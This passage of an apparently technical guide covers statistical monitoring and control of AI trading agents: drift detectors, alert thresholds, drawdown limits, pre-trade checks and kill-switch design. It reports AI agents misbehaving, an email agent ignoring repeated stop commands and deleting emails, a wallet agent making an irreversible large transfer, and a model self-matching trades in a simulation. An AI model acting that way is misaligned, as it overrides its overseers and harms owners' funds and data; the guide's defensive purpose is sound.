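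where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ controls the false alarm rate. Suppose the signal is the share of tool calls that fail, and δ is 0.002. With 100 calls in each part, the failure rate has to rise by 36 percentage points before ADWIN reacts. With 1,000 calls in each part, 12 points are enough. Newer versions use a tighter formula that takes the observed variation into account, but the method still needs a lot of data.

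In recent tests on data from outside finance, ADWIN missed many changes. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), it found 40 to 55 percent of abrupt changes, depending on the type of change, but only 10 to 34 percent of gradual ones. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports that it detected nothing in 27 set-ups with gradual drift, because the model kept learning from new data and its errors stayed too stable to trigger the test. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting load on cloud computers, ADWIN and two other classical detectors detected none of four kinds of drift. Trying three values of δ for ADWIN didn't help.

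ADWIN also drops the old data after an alert, so the faulty behaviour becomes its new baseline. An owner who uses it should keep the frozen baseline too.

### A test that stays valid at every look

An e-value can be checked any number of times, while the usual p-value is valid only for one look at a time chosen in advance. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) explains the idea as a bet. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and repeatedly stakes part of it on the agent having changed. If the agent hasn't changed, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The owner can therefore check the capital every hour and raise an alert at 20, with no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm however long the agent runs.

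Take the agent from the previous section, which normally makes about 9 percent of its purchases from the top of a list. After each purchase, the monitor multiplies its capital by

1 + 2 × (x − 0.09)

where x is 1 if the asset came from the top of the list and 0 if it didn't. The capital grows by a factor of 2.82 in the first case and shrinks to 0.82 of its size in the second. At a true share of 9 percent, the average factor is exactly 1. If the share jumps to 46.5 percent, the capital typically reaches 20 after eight or nine purchases, which is less than half a day for an agent that makes 20 a day.

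However, if a change begins after six months, the monitor must first win back what it lost on six months of bets. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a method that avoids this. The monitor starts a new bet every day and adds up the capital of all bets so far. If it raises an alert when the total reaches A, the average time until a false alarm is at least A days. The guarantee doesn't require independent or normally distributed data, but each bet must be fair or unfavourable given everything that has happened before.

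Qu and colleagues used this method to decide when a stock-picking rule had stopped working. They set A at 1,260 trading days, or five years. On simulated data, the median delay was 204 to 322 trading days, depending on how the rule's performance declined. A cumulative sum took about as long, but the researchers first had to run simulations to find its threshold. The delays are long because the signal, the link between a rule's rankings and the next day's returns, is noisy. The change they wanted to detect was only about an eighth of the signal's daily standard deviation.

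The method can also monitor text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes software that uses a language model's past outputs to work out how they may have changed, then bets on that change. This could help an owner monitor an agent's written reasoning without knowing in advance what to measure.

### Trades on the same day share a market

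If prices jump at 10 o'clock, every order the agent places in the next hour may get a worse fill. Because those fills share a cause, twenty of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

Even a small correlation between positions can make margins of error much too narrow. If m positions open on the same day and each pair has correlation r, the true variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what the usual formula gives. The second DX fleet opened about 136 positions a day, so a correlation of only 0.04 would multiply the variance by 6.4 and the margin of error by about 2.5. That is enough to explain why DX's margins of error were too narrow by about the same factor.

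The remedy is to treat each day as one observation instead of each trade, as the slippage table does. Each observation is then more reliable, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose a fault makes the earlier agent lose 5 basis points on each of its 40 daily trades, with a standard deviation of 20. If the trades were independent, the daily average would have a standard deviation of 3.2 basis points, and a cumulative sum would detect the fault in about 5 days. With a correlation of 0.1 between trades on the same day, the standard deviation is 7 and detection takes about 19 days. By then, the agent has lost 3.7 percent of its account, compared with 1 percent if the trades were independent.

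The owner can recover part of this time by adjusting for market conditions that the trades share. Dividing slippage by the day's volatility helps, and so does subtracting the average slippage of similar agents on the same day. The owner should also compare groups of agents over the same dates. After checking which days each group had traded, Barton and colleagues had to retract two claims that only one type of agent was profitable.

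Different days aren't fully independent either, because a volatile day often follows another. Qu and colleagues measured the effect on a simple betting test that should have accepted at most 5 percent of worthless stock-picking rules. It accepted 6.0 percent when each day's result had a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, and 15.4 percent at a correlation of 0.4. They then subtracted the predictable part from each observation:

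adjusted x_t = x_t − r × x_(t−1)

where r is the estimated correlation between neighbouring days. This brought the rates down to 2.0 and 2.4 percent. The adjustment also shrinks a lasting shift by the fraction r, so a real fault takes longer to detect.

Another remedy is to set the detector's threshold using the agent's history. Software draws blocks of consecutive days at random from the baseline, joins them into thousands of artificial histories and counts how often the detector raises a false alarm. The blocks preserve most of the links between neighbouring days. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) used blocks of 10 to 63 trading days to check that investment strategies did worse after launch than in their backtests. How many false alarms an owner should accept depends on what they cost, which the next section covers.

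The same replay corrects for extreme values, which are more common in trading than in a normal distribution. If z follows a typical heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the three-sigma limit raises a false alarm about every 76 observations instead of every 370. Lucas and Saccucci also describe a version of the weighted average in which a single extreme value is less likely to trigger an alarm.

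### Checking the same result again and again

An owner who keeps retesting a growing record will eventually find a "change" by chance. DX retested this way, and the p-value moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 to 0.0277.

Suppose the owner tests all the data so far at the end of each day and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a change. After 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25 percent, and it keeps rising. The owner can avoid this by testing once, on a date chosen in advance, or by using an e-value. A cumulative sum is also safe to check after every observation, because its average time between false alarms is calculated on that assumption.

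In an experiment on simulated stock-picking rules, Qu and colleagues included an ordinary t-test that was recalculated every day after the first 60 and accepted a rule as soon as the p-value fell to 0.05. This and two other lax procedures accepted 26 to 85 worthless rules per 100 candidates, while the betting test accepted none. However, the betting test took about 500 trading days to accept a good rule in the researchers' ten-year test on Chinese stocks.

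Trying many definitions of a signal causes the same kind of error. Barton and colleagues describe a result that was statistically significant under only one of 35 overlapping definitions, and they treat it as chance. An owner who wants to track "purchases of fast-rising assets" should decide how fast and over how many hours before looking at the results, or else report the outcome for every definition tried. If several signals feed one alarm, each needs a stricter threshold. With three signals and a 5 percent limit on the overall false-alarm rate, the simplest rule is to raise the alarm when any one of them has a p-value below about 1.7 percent.

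### Identical agents with different results

In three pairs of DX agents, the two agents had the same instructions and ran 15 minutes apart. One pair ended at −$88 and +$21, another at +$17 and −$38, and the third at +$9 and −$75. Since the instructions were the same, these differences of $55 to $109 came from the timing and the model's own randomness.

If an owner changes an agent's prompt and the new version earns $50 more than the old one, it may only have started at a luckier minute. To check, the owner can run several identical copies with staggered starts, in paper trading if necessary, and measure how far apart their results end up. The owner should treat any difference between versions that is no larger than this spread as noise.

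Averaging over many copies reduces the noise, but slowly. The three DX pairs suggest a typical difference of about $86. An owner would need more than 100 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of $20. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show why comparing one agent with one other is close to useless. An owner needs far fewer copies to detect changes in behaviour, such as leverage or the mix of assets.

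### Tests on trading accounts and language models

Peng's study is the largest recent test of whether changes in behaviour give early warning of a trader's collapse. He started with all 37,895 accounts on Hyperliquid's public ranking and kept the 10,395 that had once held at least $25,000. Over 11 months, 2,621 of them "blew up" outside market-wide crashes, meaning they fell more than 70 percent from their peak, mainly through trading losses, without recovering within 30 days. The data don't show which accounts belonged to people and which to software.

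Peng then checked 2,477 of these accounts for signs of worsening behaviour, such as a jump in leverage or fewer stop orders. In 69 percent, no such sign appeared before the collapse. Only 216 accounts (9 percent) showed a sign before they had fallen 10 percent from their peak. The median warning time for these accounts was 13 days, and the sign was rising leverage in all but one.

He also built a detector from three groups of signals: leverage and trade size, the use of stop orders, and habits such as adding to losing positions. It used a test that stays valid no matter how often the data are checked. He fixed all the settings in advance and ran it once on accounts he had set aside, of which 990 had blown up and 404 had stayed stable. The table compares it with three simpler rules.

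| Detector | Blow-ups it flagged in advance | Stable accounts it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's three-part detector | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Leverage unusually high for that account | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Drawdown speeding up | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Higher leverage while adding to a losing position | 15.3% | 17.1% |

None of the four detectors did much better than picking accounts at random, which would flag the same share of both groups. An earlier version of the study reported a useful detector, but that version counted large withdrawals as trading losses. In the new data, withdrawals accounted for 65 percent of the apparent collapses.

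Peng concludes that a simple limit on drawdown protects an account better than watching behaviour. That is convincing for sudden losses, but his leverage figures were rough estimates from public orders, while an owner has exact figures for their own agent. The study also tested whether behaviour predicts a collapse, which is harder than noticing that a provider has changed the model or that fills have become worse. A trader who was always reckless shows no change in behaviour to detect, and neither do the DX agents that used five-to-one leverage in every market, so owners need fixed risk limits as well as a comparison with the baseline.

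*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on long conversations with language models. The researchers chose the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each of these two models had 18 conversations with a planned change and 12 without. A cumulative sum detected 6 of the 18 changes for one model and 1 for the other. A simple threshold on a different signal detected 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations.

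The detector performed poorly partly because it was designed to collect data for its first 40 turns, and the first change came at turn 34. The failure also suggests that an owner who moves an agent to a new model should build a new baseline and set the thresholds again.

There is even less evidence from live trading. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) describes a stock-ranking model that its developers replaced three times in response to drift alerts. The live record covers four weekly signals during a single market shock over tariffs. The developers present this record only as an illustration and don't claim that the alerts improved returns.

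## Setting alert thresholds

Every detector needs a threshold at which it raises an alert, and the owner should choose it differently for hard limits and statistical alerts. A hard limit, such as a maximum drawdown or order size, depends on how much money the owner can afford to lose, and it applies whether or not anything is wrong with the agent. The threshold for a statistical alert depends on the cost of investigating a false alarm and the cost of a real fault for as long as nobody notices it.

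An owner who treats a hard limit like a statistical alert may loosen it because it keeps stopping an agent that is working properly, and then lose more than they can afford. The opposite mistake is to wait for a large loss before investigating bad fills, which a detector could have flagged within days.

### Hard limits

Suppose the owner of a $1,000 account can afford to lose $200 from its highest point. Halting the agent at a drawdown of 20 percent would be too late, because prices may keep falling while the software sells the positions. The limit has to leave room for this:

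halt level = affordable loss − leverage × largest price fall expected before the positions close

If the owner can afford to lose 20 percent of the account and allows for a 5 percent fall in prices, an agent without leverage should halt at a 15 percent loss. With two-to-one leverage, it should halt at 10 percent. At five to one, the same fall costs 25 percent of the account, so no halt level works and the owner has to restrict the leverage first.

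Order limits depend on how much the agent can do before someone checks on it. Even a limit that sounds cautious, such as five $200 orders a day, lets an agent put the whole $1,000 into one bad idea within a day.

### Why a drawdown is weak evidence that a strategy has failed

Many owners also treat the drawdown limit as a test of the strategy, which it does badly. Suppose an account's value follows a random walk with an average yearly return m and a yearly volatility s (the standard deviation of its returns). Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time until the account first falls by D from its peak, based on earlier work by Taylor and Lehoczky:

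average time = (s² / 2m²) × (e^(2mD/s²) − 1 − 2mD/s²)

For a healthy agent that earns 10 percent a year with 20 percent volatility and has a 10 percent drawdown limit, s²/2m² is 2 years and 2mD/s² is 0.5. The average time to reach the limit is therefore 2 × (e^0.5 − 1.5), or 0.297 years, which is about 3.6 months. If the strategy fails and loses 10 percent a year instead, the average time is 2.6 months.

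| Drawdown limit | Agent gains 10% a year | Agent earns nothing | Agent loses 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 months | 0.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 20% | 17 months | 12 months | 8.8 months |
| 30% | 48 months | 27 months | 17 months |

An owner learns very little about a strategy from a 10 percent drawdown after three months. A 30 percent limit better separates good strategies from failed ones, but it triggers only after the owner has lost almost a third of the money.

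A more complex formula would not detect the change much sooner than the drawdown does, because the returns are too noisy. The drawdown is already a good summary of them. It equals the cumulative sum from the previous section when the owner feeds in the agent's daily losses and sets the allowance to zero. Zero is the standard allowance for detecting a change from a 10 percent gain to a 10 percent loss, because it lies halfway between the two.

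In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017), Rej, Seager and Bouchaud of the hedge fund Capital Fund Management calculated how bad a drawdown must be before it counts against the assumed Sharpe ratio. They found that a strategy with a ratio of 1 and a ten-year record has a 5 percent chance of being in a drawdown deeper than 1.5 times its yearly volatility, which is a fall of 30 percent if volatility is 20 percent. For a strategy with a ratio of about 0.5, like the agent in the example, there is a 5 percent chance that the current drawdown has already lasted seven years or more.

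A drawdown beyond these limits could be bad luck, or the owner may have overestimated the Sharpe ratio. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell these two explanations apart, but they still consider it useful as a precaution. The random walk may also understate how often large drawdowns happen, for example because volatile days come in clusters.

Bailey and López de Prado estimate in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule* that when firms dismiss managers over drawdowns, they dismiss up to three times as many skilled managers as they intended to, because they assume that returns are independent and normally distributed.

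Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020) found in *Drawdowns* that drawdown rules can improve investment results over time by detecting managers who have lost their ability to outperform. This is consistent with the table, in which a failed strategy reaches every limit sooner. A small difference is probably worth more to an investor who can easily move money between managers than to the owner of a single agent.

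A drawdown limit caps the loss even if the drawdown reveals little about the strategy, because the limit triggers on the amount lost, whatever the cause. A failed strategy that halts at a 10 percent loss can't keep trading until it has lost 40 percent. The cap isn't exact, since prices can jump past the limit before the software sells.

How much this protection costs depends on what the owner does after a halt. The healthy agent in the example would halt a little over three times a year. If the owner takes a week to check it before each restart, the agent misses about three weeks of trading a year, worth around 0.6 percent of the account. An owner who abandons the strategy at the first halt will usually abandon a good one within a few months.

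If the software measures drawdown from the account's value at each restart, every restart permits another loss of 10 percent, and three halts in a row leave only 73 percent of the money. An owner who uses this method therefore also needs a limit on the total loss, measured from the highest value the account has ever had.

### Scaling limits with volatility

The amount an owner can afford to lose doesn't grow when markets become more volatile, so the positions have to shrink. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) simulates thousands of trading records to find how large a drawdown to expect. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the worst drawdown in the first year has a median of 0.9 times the yearly volatility and exceeds 1.57 times the yearly volatility in one record in ten.

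For the agent with a volatility of 20 percent, these figures are 18 and 31 percent, so a halt level of 15 percent would stop it in most years. To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a halt in the first year, the agent needs a volatility of about 9.6 percent (15 / 1.57). The owner can achieve this by letting it invest only half the account.

Landolfi also warns against using a single table for every strategy. Some strategies make many small gains and an occasional severe loss, and their drawdowns differ from those of a random walk with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility.

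The owner can apply the same idea to each position by limiting how much a typical hour may change the collateral:

maximum leverage = permitted hourly change / typical hourly price move

A permitted change of 1.5 percent would have let the agents in the second DX fleet use leverage of almost 5 in the calmest sixth of their positions, where the typical move was 0.31 percent, but only about 2 in the third-calmest group. Barton and colleagues recommend building such a rule into the order-placing tool, because prompting the model to be cautious didn't change the size of its positions.

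Widening stop orders in a volatile market keeps ordinary price swings from triggering them, but it also gives a position more room to lose money, so it makes sense only if the position is smaller to begin with. When Barton and colleagues tested wider stops on the most volatile quarter of positions, results got worse by 69 basis points, with a margin of error from 17 to 116.

A limit based on recent volatility is loosest after a quiet day, which may be just before prices jump. The owner can reduce this risk by using the higher of two figures, such as the typical hourly move over the past day and over the past three months. If these are 0.31 and 0.90 percent, the maximum leverage is 1.7 instead of almost 5. A fixed maximum on leverage should also apply, in case both figures are too low.

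### Notice, restriction and halt

With only one limit, the owner can only do nothing or stop the agent. Three tiers allow a milder response to weaker evidence. The table below is for the agent that invests half the account, so its expected return is 5 percent a year and its volatility is 10 percent. The average times come from the drawdown formula.

| Tier | Drawdown | Average time until a healthy agent reaches it | Other triggers | Response |
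|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5% | 3.6 months | A statistical alert on one signal | A person checks the log within a day |
| Restriction | 10% | 17 months | Alerts on two unrelated signals, or a position without a stop order | The agent may only reduce its positions |
| Halt | 15% | 4 years | A trade outside the mandate, or holdings that don't match the broker's records | The agent may not trade until a person has reviewed it |

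The other triggers differ in how often they raise false alarms. Software can confirm a mismatch with the broker's records, so a mismatch alone justifies a halt. A single statistical alert may well be due to chance, and an owner who halts the agent for every one will lose many good trading days.

The gap between two tiers has to be wide enough to allow a response to the first before the account reaches the second. For this agent, 5 percent is about eight times a typical daily move, so a person has time to act on a notice. In the most volatile markets, the collateral of the second DX fleet's positions typically changed by almost 9 percent in an hour. An account fully committed to such a position could pass through all three tiers before anyone read the first message, so its restriction and halt would both have to be automatic.

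### What false alarms and missed faults cost

For a statistical alert, the owner can compare thresholds by their expected yearly cost:

yearly cost = false alarms per year × cost of each + faults per year × loss per day × days to detect

Suppose checking a false alarm costs $50 in staff time, and the agent develops one fault a year that loses 0.2 percent of the account per day. The detector is the cumulative sum with k = 0.5, and the fault shifts its signal by one standard deviation. The table gives the approximate cost over 250 trading days for three account sizes.

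| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the fault | $1,000 account | $10,000 account | $100,000 account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 | $225 | $340 | $1,490 |
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 | $91 | $242 | $1,750 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 | $48 | $235 | $2,110 |
| 6 | 1,290 | 12.4 | $34 | $258 | $2,490 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 14.4 | $32 | $292 | $2,880 |

The agent and the fault are the same in all three accounts, but the cheapest of these thresholds is 7 for the small account, 5 for the middle one and 3 for the large one. The fault costs the large account $200 a day, so finding it four days sooner is worth investigating several false alarms a year. In the $1,000 account, one false alarm costs as much as 25 days of the fault.

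If the software automatically restricts the agent for a few hours, and this costs $5 in missed trades, the best threshold for the small account falls to 5 and the yearly cost drops to about $23.

The costs in this example are invented, and most owners will have to guess their own. The guess doesn't need to be precise, because the yearly cost for the $10,000 account varies by only $23 between thresholds of 4 and 6.

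Investors face the same choice when they look for skilled fund managers among many unskilled ones. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) describes a way to set the threshold from the number of missed managers an investor will accept for each false discovery, so the investor can give more weight to one error than the other. Harvey and Liu also found that existing methods often fail to identify managers who outperform, which is the usual result of guarding mainly against false discoveries.

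### One hundred agents with twenty signals each

A three-sigma limit raises a false alarm about once in 370 checks. An owner who checks 20 signals a day on one agent would get a false alarm about every 18 days. A company with 100 such agents makes 2,000 checks a day and would get about 5.4 false alarms a day. With the heavy-tailed data described in the previous section, where a false alarm occurs once in 76 checks, it would get about 26 a day.

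These alarms won't arrive evenly. The agents trade in the same markets, so there may be none for a week and then several dozen on a morning when prices jump. Correlation between the signals doesn't change the average number of alarms, but it means a burst of them in the same minute may have one cause.

To get one false alarm per trading week, the company needs a limit of about 3.9 standard deviations, which only one check in 10,000 crosses by chance. Real faults then take longer to detect. A lasting shift of three standard deviations takes 5.4 days on average instead of 2, and a shift of two takes 34 days instead of 6.

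A stricter threshold delays detection less with the cumulative sum. Raising h from 5 to about 8 also reduces its false alarms to one per 10,000 checks, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only from 10 days to 16. The company can also set looser thresholds for the signals that reveal the most expensive faults and stricter ones for the rest, as long as the total number of false alarms stays within what its staff can handle.

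Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are false. In the most common version, the software sorts the day's 2,000 p-values from smallest to largest. If the company accepts a rate of 10 percent, the software compares the smallest with 0.1/2,000, the second with 0.2/2,000, and so on. It then raises an alert for the last value that passes and for every smaller one. If one agent has a fault, its p-value must be below 0.00005. If ten signals change at once, 0.0005 is enough for all ten, so the test is more sensitive on days when a provider has replaced a model that many agents use. Harvey and Liu set thresholds for this rate too, using a method that repeatedly resamples the data.

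Hard limits don't belong in this calculation. A drawdown of 15 percent is a drawdown of 15 percent however many agents the company runs.

### When the fault is rare

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alerts, because healthy cases greatly outnumber faulty ones. For example, DX's check on written orders flagged the riskiest tenth, and the table shows how those flags turned out.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
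|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidated | 71 | 134 | 205 |
| Not liquidated | 568 | 5,617 | 6,185 |
| Total | 639 | 5,751 | 6,390 |

About 11 percent of the flags were right, compared with about 9 percent for the version without a language model, which caught 57 liquidations.

The share of correct flags depends on three numbers: the share of bad cases the detector catches (c), the share of good cases it flags by mistake (f), and the base rate (b), which is how common bad cases are:

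share of flags that are right = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

In the DX check, the detector caught 35 percent of liquidations (c) and wrongly flagged 9.2 percent of other positions (f), and 3.2 percent of all positions ended in liquidation (b). If the same detector ran in a calm period when only 0.5 percent of positions ended in liquidation, fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. Even if a better detector caught 90 percent of liquidations and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of other positions, 63 percent of its flags would be wrong at DX's base rate.

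A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be worth using if acting on a flag costs little. The DX check raises eight needless flags for each liquidation it catches, so acting on every flag is worthwhile when preventing a liquidation saves more than eight times what a needless intervention costs. A person would have had to examine about 14 orders a day to find one or two that ended in liquidation. Software could instead halve the leverage of every flagged order at very little cost, especially in a fleet whose typical position lost money anyway.

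Barton and colleagues rightly call this result provisional. The language model's advantage of 14 liquidations is small, and the 90 percent interval for the improvement in ranking quality (0.001 to 0.031) barely excludes zero.

An even simpler rule, flagging every position of the momentum agents with the highest trading-frequency setting, would have done better on the same data. It would have caught 128 liquidations with only slightly more flags. The comparison favors this rule, because DX found the dangerous combination by looking at these same liquidations. But the result is still a reason for an owner to try a rule based on the agent's settings before building anything more complicated.

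### The price of a check

Pre-trade checks have thresholds too, and a strict one can block useful trades. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated market with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model could place and cancel orders once a minute. It had to buy a fixed amount in one task and act as a market maker in the other, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one.

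Neither model broke any of the study's conduct rules in the buying task. As a market maker without checks, Sonnet traded against its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions when it received only the task description. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct, it did so in 2 of 30. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions, with and without the reminder combined.

With the checks switched on, no session contained a self-match, which was guaranteed because one check rejects any order that would trade against the agent's own. Less predictably, the checks also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills (the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold) by about 15 percent.

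Only 16 of the 89 rejected orders would have caused a self-match. Another 63 broke a limit on the number of prices at which the agent could have orders waiting, and 9 exceeded a cap on the total size of waiting orders. An owner who wanted only to prevent self-matches could probably have dropped the limit on the number of prices and lost far fewer fills. That limit might still be worth the lost fills for an agent with other faults, but these sessions provide no evidence of that.

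The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no clear effect on its fills. Haiku, which rarely self-matched, lost 2.8 of its roughly 13 fills per session and showed no measurable improvement. A control that suits one model may therefore need retesting when the model changes.

Nandi and colleagues also ran ordinary trading programs through the checks to see how much different thresholds interfered with them. Capping waiting orders at twice the amount typically on offer at the best price had almost no effect on a small market maker or on two programs that bought in stages. When they halved the cap, one of the buying programs filled 20 percentage points less of its order and a large market maker could hardly trade, but the small market maker was still unaffected. A limit has almost no effect on normal trading until it starts blocking orders, so an owner can find a reasonable level by replaying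 a few weeks of normal orders against several candidate limits and counting the rejections.

Some problematic order patterns got past the study's fixed rules, so the researchers also trained a statistical detector on examples of normal and problematic trading. They chose a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5 percent of the normal sessions in the training data. In new sessions, the detector flagged none of the 400 sessions by four of the normal traders, but 15 of the 100 by the large market maker, which often replaces its orders.

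The false alarm rate across all 500 normal sessions was 3 percent, but every false alarm concerned the same trader. An owner with several agents should therefore calculate the rate for each one separately, because a low overall rate can hide a busy but healthy agent that is flagged constantly.

Checks and detectors can also interfere with each other. If a pre-trade check rejects orders above $200 and a detector flags filled orders above $300, the detector will never raise an alert. The owner should count rejected orders instead, since a sudden rise shows that the agent keeps submitting orders above the limit.

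The exact costs in the study are unlikely to carry over to a real market. The sessions were short, both models came from one company, and the researchers designed the market, the rules and the detectors themselves. They also left out the 7 to 8 percent of sessions in which a model gave an unreadable reply. The method is easier to reuse, because an owner can run the same agent with and without each check and compare what the check prevents with what it costs.

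## Restricting or stopping an agent

Most alerts don't justify stopping an agent completely. Many turn out to be false alarms, and a stopped agent can't sell a losing position. The owner therefore needs responses of different strengths. The table lists seven, from mildest to strongest.

| Intervention | Trigger it suits | Speed | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a person | One statistical alert | Seconds to send, minutes to hours until someone reads it | None directly, but the agent keeps trading in the meantime |
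| Require approval | Unusual choices with no clear cause | Minutes to hours for each order | Late fills and missed exits |
| Cut the size of new orders | Several weak alerts, or a more volatile market | From the next order | Smaller gains if the agent is healthy |
| Allow only orders that reduce risk | A position without a stop order, or alerts on two unrelated signals | From the next order | Missed purchases, broken hedges |
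| Cancel open orders | A flood of orders, old prices or a crash | Usually seconds | Loss of protective stop orders |
| Close positions | Liquidation is near, or nobody can manage the positions | Seconds for a heavily traded stock, hours or days in a thin market | Fees, bad prices and a missed recovery |
| Revoke access | A stolen key, or transfers outside the mandate | Seconds | Positions that the software can no longer manage |

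### Approval, smaller orders and reduce-only trading

Approval lets a person reject a bad order, but the market moves while the order waits. In *AllPath*, 12 stock orders went through an approval queue in about seven weeks, and the operator rejected one. The agent noted delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes. One order was supposed to sell shares of the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 and filled at $1,038. Another was supposed to buy below $1,030 and filled at $1,034.

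The approval screen therefore shows the current price beside the price that triggered the order. In the system's demonstration data, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 fires at $154.62, but the stock costs $164.15 by the time the operator looks. An operator who saw only the original request could approve a purchase at 6.2 percent above the trigger price.

Delay does more damage when the agent is trying to exit a position. A leveraged position can lose much of its collateral within hours, so a stop-loss shouldn't wait for a person's approval. *AllPath* lets its stop-loss rules trigger sales without approval.

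Reducing order sizes is a good automatic response to weak evidence of a fault. If a fault costs 0.2 percent of the account a day, halving every order reduces the loss to 0.1 percent. An agent without a fault keeps earning something, and the detectors keep receiving data. But smaller orders don't change the positions the agent already holds.

A reduce-only rule lets the agent sell what it owns but not buy more. The rule has to count open orders. If the account holds 8 shares of ROAR and the agent has two open orders to sell 8 shares each, either order alone would reduce the position, but filling both would leave the account owing 8 shares.

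The rule can also allow a trade that increases risk when two positions offset each other. Suppose an agent owns $5,000 of ROAR and has sold short $5,000 of a stock with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.9. The pair is about as risky as a single position of $2,236 (5,000 × √(2 − 2 × 0.9)). Selling the ROAR passes a simple reduce-only check but more than doubles the account's risk. The software should calculate the effect on the whole account, as it does for position limits.

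Other limits shouldn't block an agent from closing a position. *AllPath* never applies its order-value caps to orders that close an option position, because a check that traps the owner in a losing position is itself dangerous.

### What remains after the agent stops

Stopping an agent prevents new mistakes but doesn't change what the account holds. After a halt, the five-to-one ROAR position described earlier would still be liquidated at about $84.21, and the owner would have switched off the software that might have sold before then. Someone has to decide separately whether to keep each position with a stop order, reduce it gradually or close it at once.

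Closing a position because of a false alarm costs at least the trading fees. In the first DX fleet, which paid 2.3 percent per trade, selling a token and buying it back cost about 4.5 percent of its value. In the second fleet, closing and reopening a position cost 0.11 percent of its value at the usual fee, or 0.55 percent of the collateral at five-to-one leverage.

In a thin market, the price itself is the larger cost. Many crypto tokens trade against a pool that holds some of the token and some cash. In the simplest kind of pool, a seller of n tokens receives

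cash received = C × n / (N + n)

where N is the number of tokens in the pool and C is the cash, before fees. Suppose the pool holds 100,000 tokens and $100,000, so the quoted price is $1. An agent that sells 5,000 tokens gets $4,762, about 5 percent less than the quoted value. If it sells 50,000 at once, it gets only $33,333, a third less.

Ten sales of 5,000 tokens would bring in $47,619 if other traders push the price back up to $1 after each sale. If the price doesn't recover between sales, they bring in the same $33,333 as one large sale. Waiting also carries the risk that the price will move. If a typical hourly move is 1.75 percent, a typical move over four hours is about 3.5 percent. That risk is small compared with losing a third of the value immediately, unless the position is close to liquidation or the token is collapsing.

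The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens got less than a tenth of their quoted value, probably because the market was thin. By the time of SolanaFloor's report, the same number of tokens were quoted at almost $550,000, although he couldn't have sold them all at that price either.

Lobstar Wilde's transfer was also final. No operator can undo a confirmed transfer on a public blockchain, so the owner depends on the recipient to send the money back. By contrast, a stock exchange can cancel some clearly erroneous trades, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. The OECD entry on the case lists irreversible transactions among the risks of letting AI manage a crypto wallet.

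Any control over such transfers has to act before the agent sends them. The wallet can reject transfers above a set amount, allow transfers only to approved addresses, or hold only as much as the owner can afford to lose. Lobstar Wilde's usual gifts were worth a few hundred dollars, so a $500 cap would have blocked the mistake. According to SolanaFloor, the agent's developer had argued for shaping agents' motivations rather than telling them what not to do. A wallet limit is compatible with that view because it doesn't depend on instructions to the agent.

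### Where the controls have to be

A message telling an agent to stop is only more text for the model to read. The agent may not read the message until its next turn, and may misinterpret or ignore it. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, had this problem in February 2026 with an agent that managed her email and ran on OpenClaw, the same software that Lobstar Wilde used.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue had told the agent to ask for approval, but it lost this instruction when the software shortened its conversation history. The agent continued despite repeated commands to stop, and she had to shut it down on the computer that hosted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete them. Both entries rely on Yue's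 account.

Shutting down the program works whatever the model does, but it leaves open orders at the exchange, where they can still fill. It also requires access to a computer that may have crashed or lost its connection. A reliable kill switch therefore runs separately from the agent and acts through the broker or exchange. It should work in this order:

1. Block new orders at the last point before the market, so that the agent can't replace the orders the switch is about to cancel.
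2. Cancel the open orders, except for stop orders that protect a position.
3. Get the remaining orders, recent fills and positions from the broker, since an order can fill while its cancellation is on the way.
4. Check that every remaining position has a stop order of the right size, and place any that are missing.
5. Alert a person, and keep the block in place until that person removes it.

The kill switch needs its own login or key. If it shares the agent's key, revoking that key also prevents the switch from cancelling orders. The owner of an ordinary crypto wallet can't revoke its private key and has to move the assets to a new wallet instead.

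The agent must not be able to change the switch that stops it or its own permissions. *AllPath*'s agent can propose new trading rules, but code prevents those proposals from changing whether a strategy is active or needs approval.

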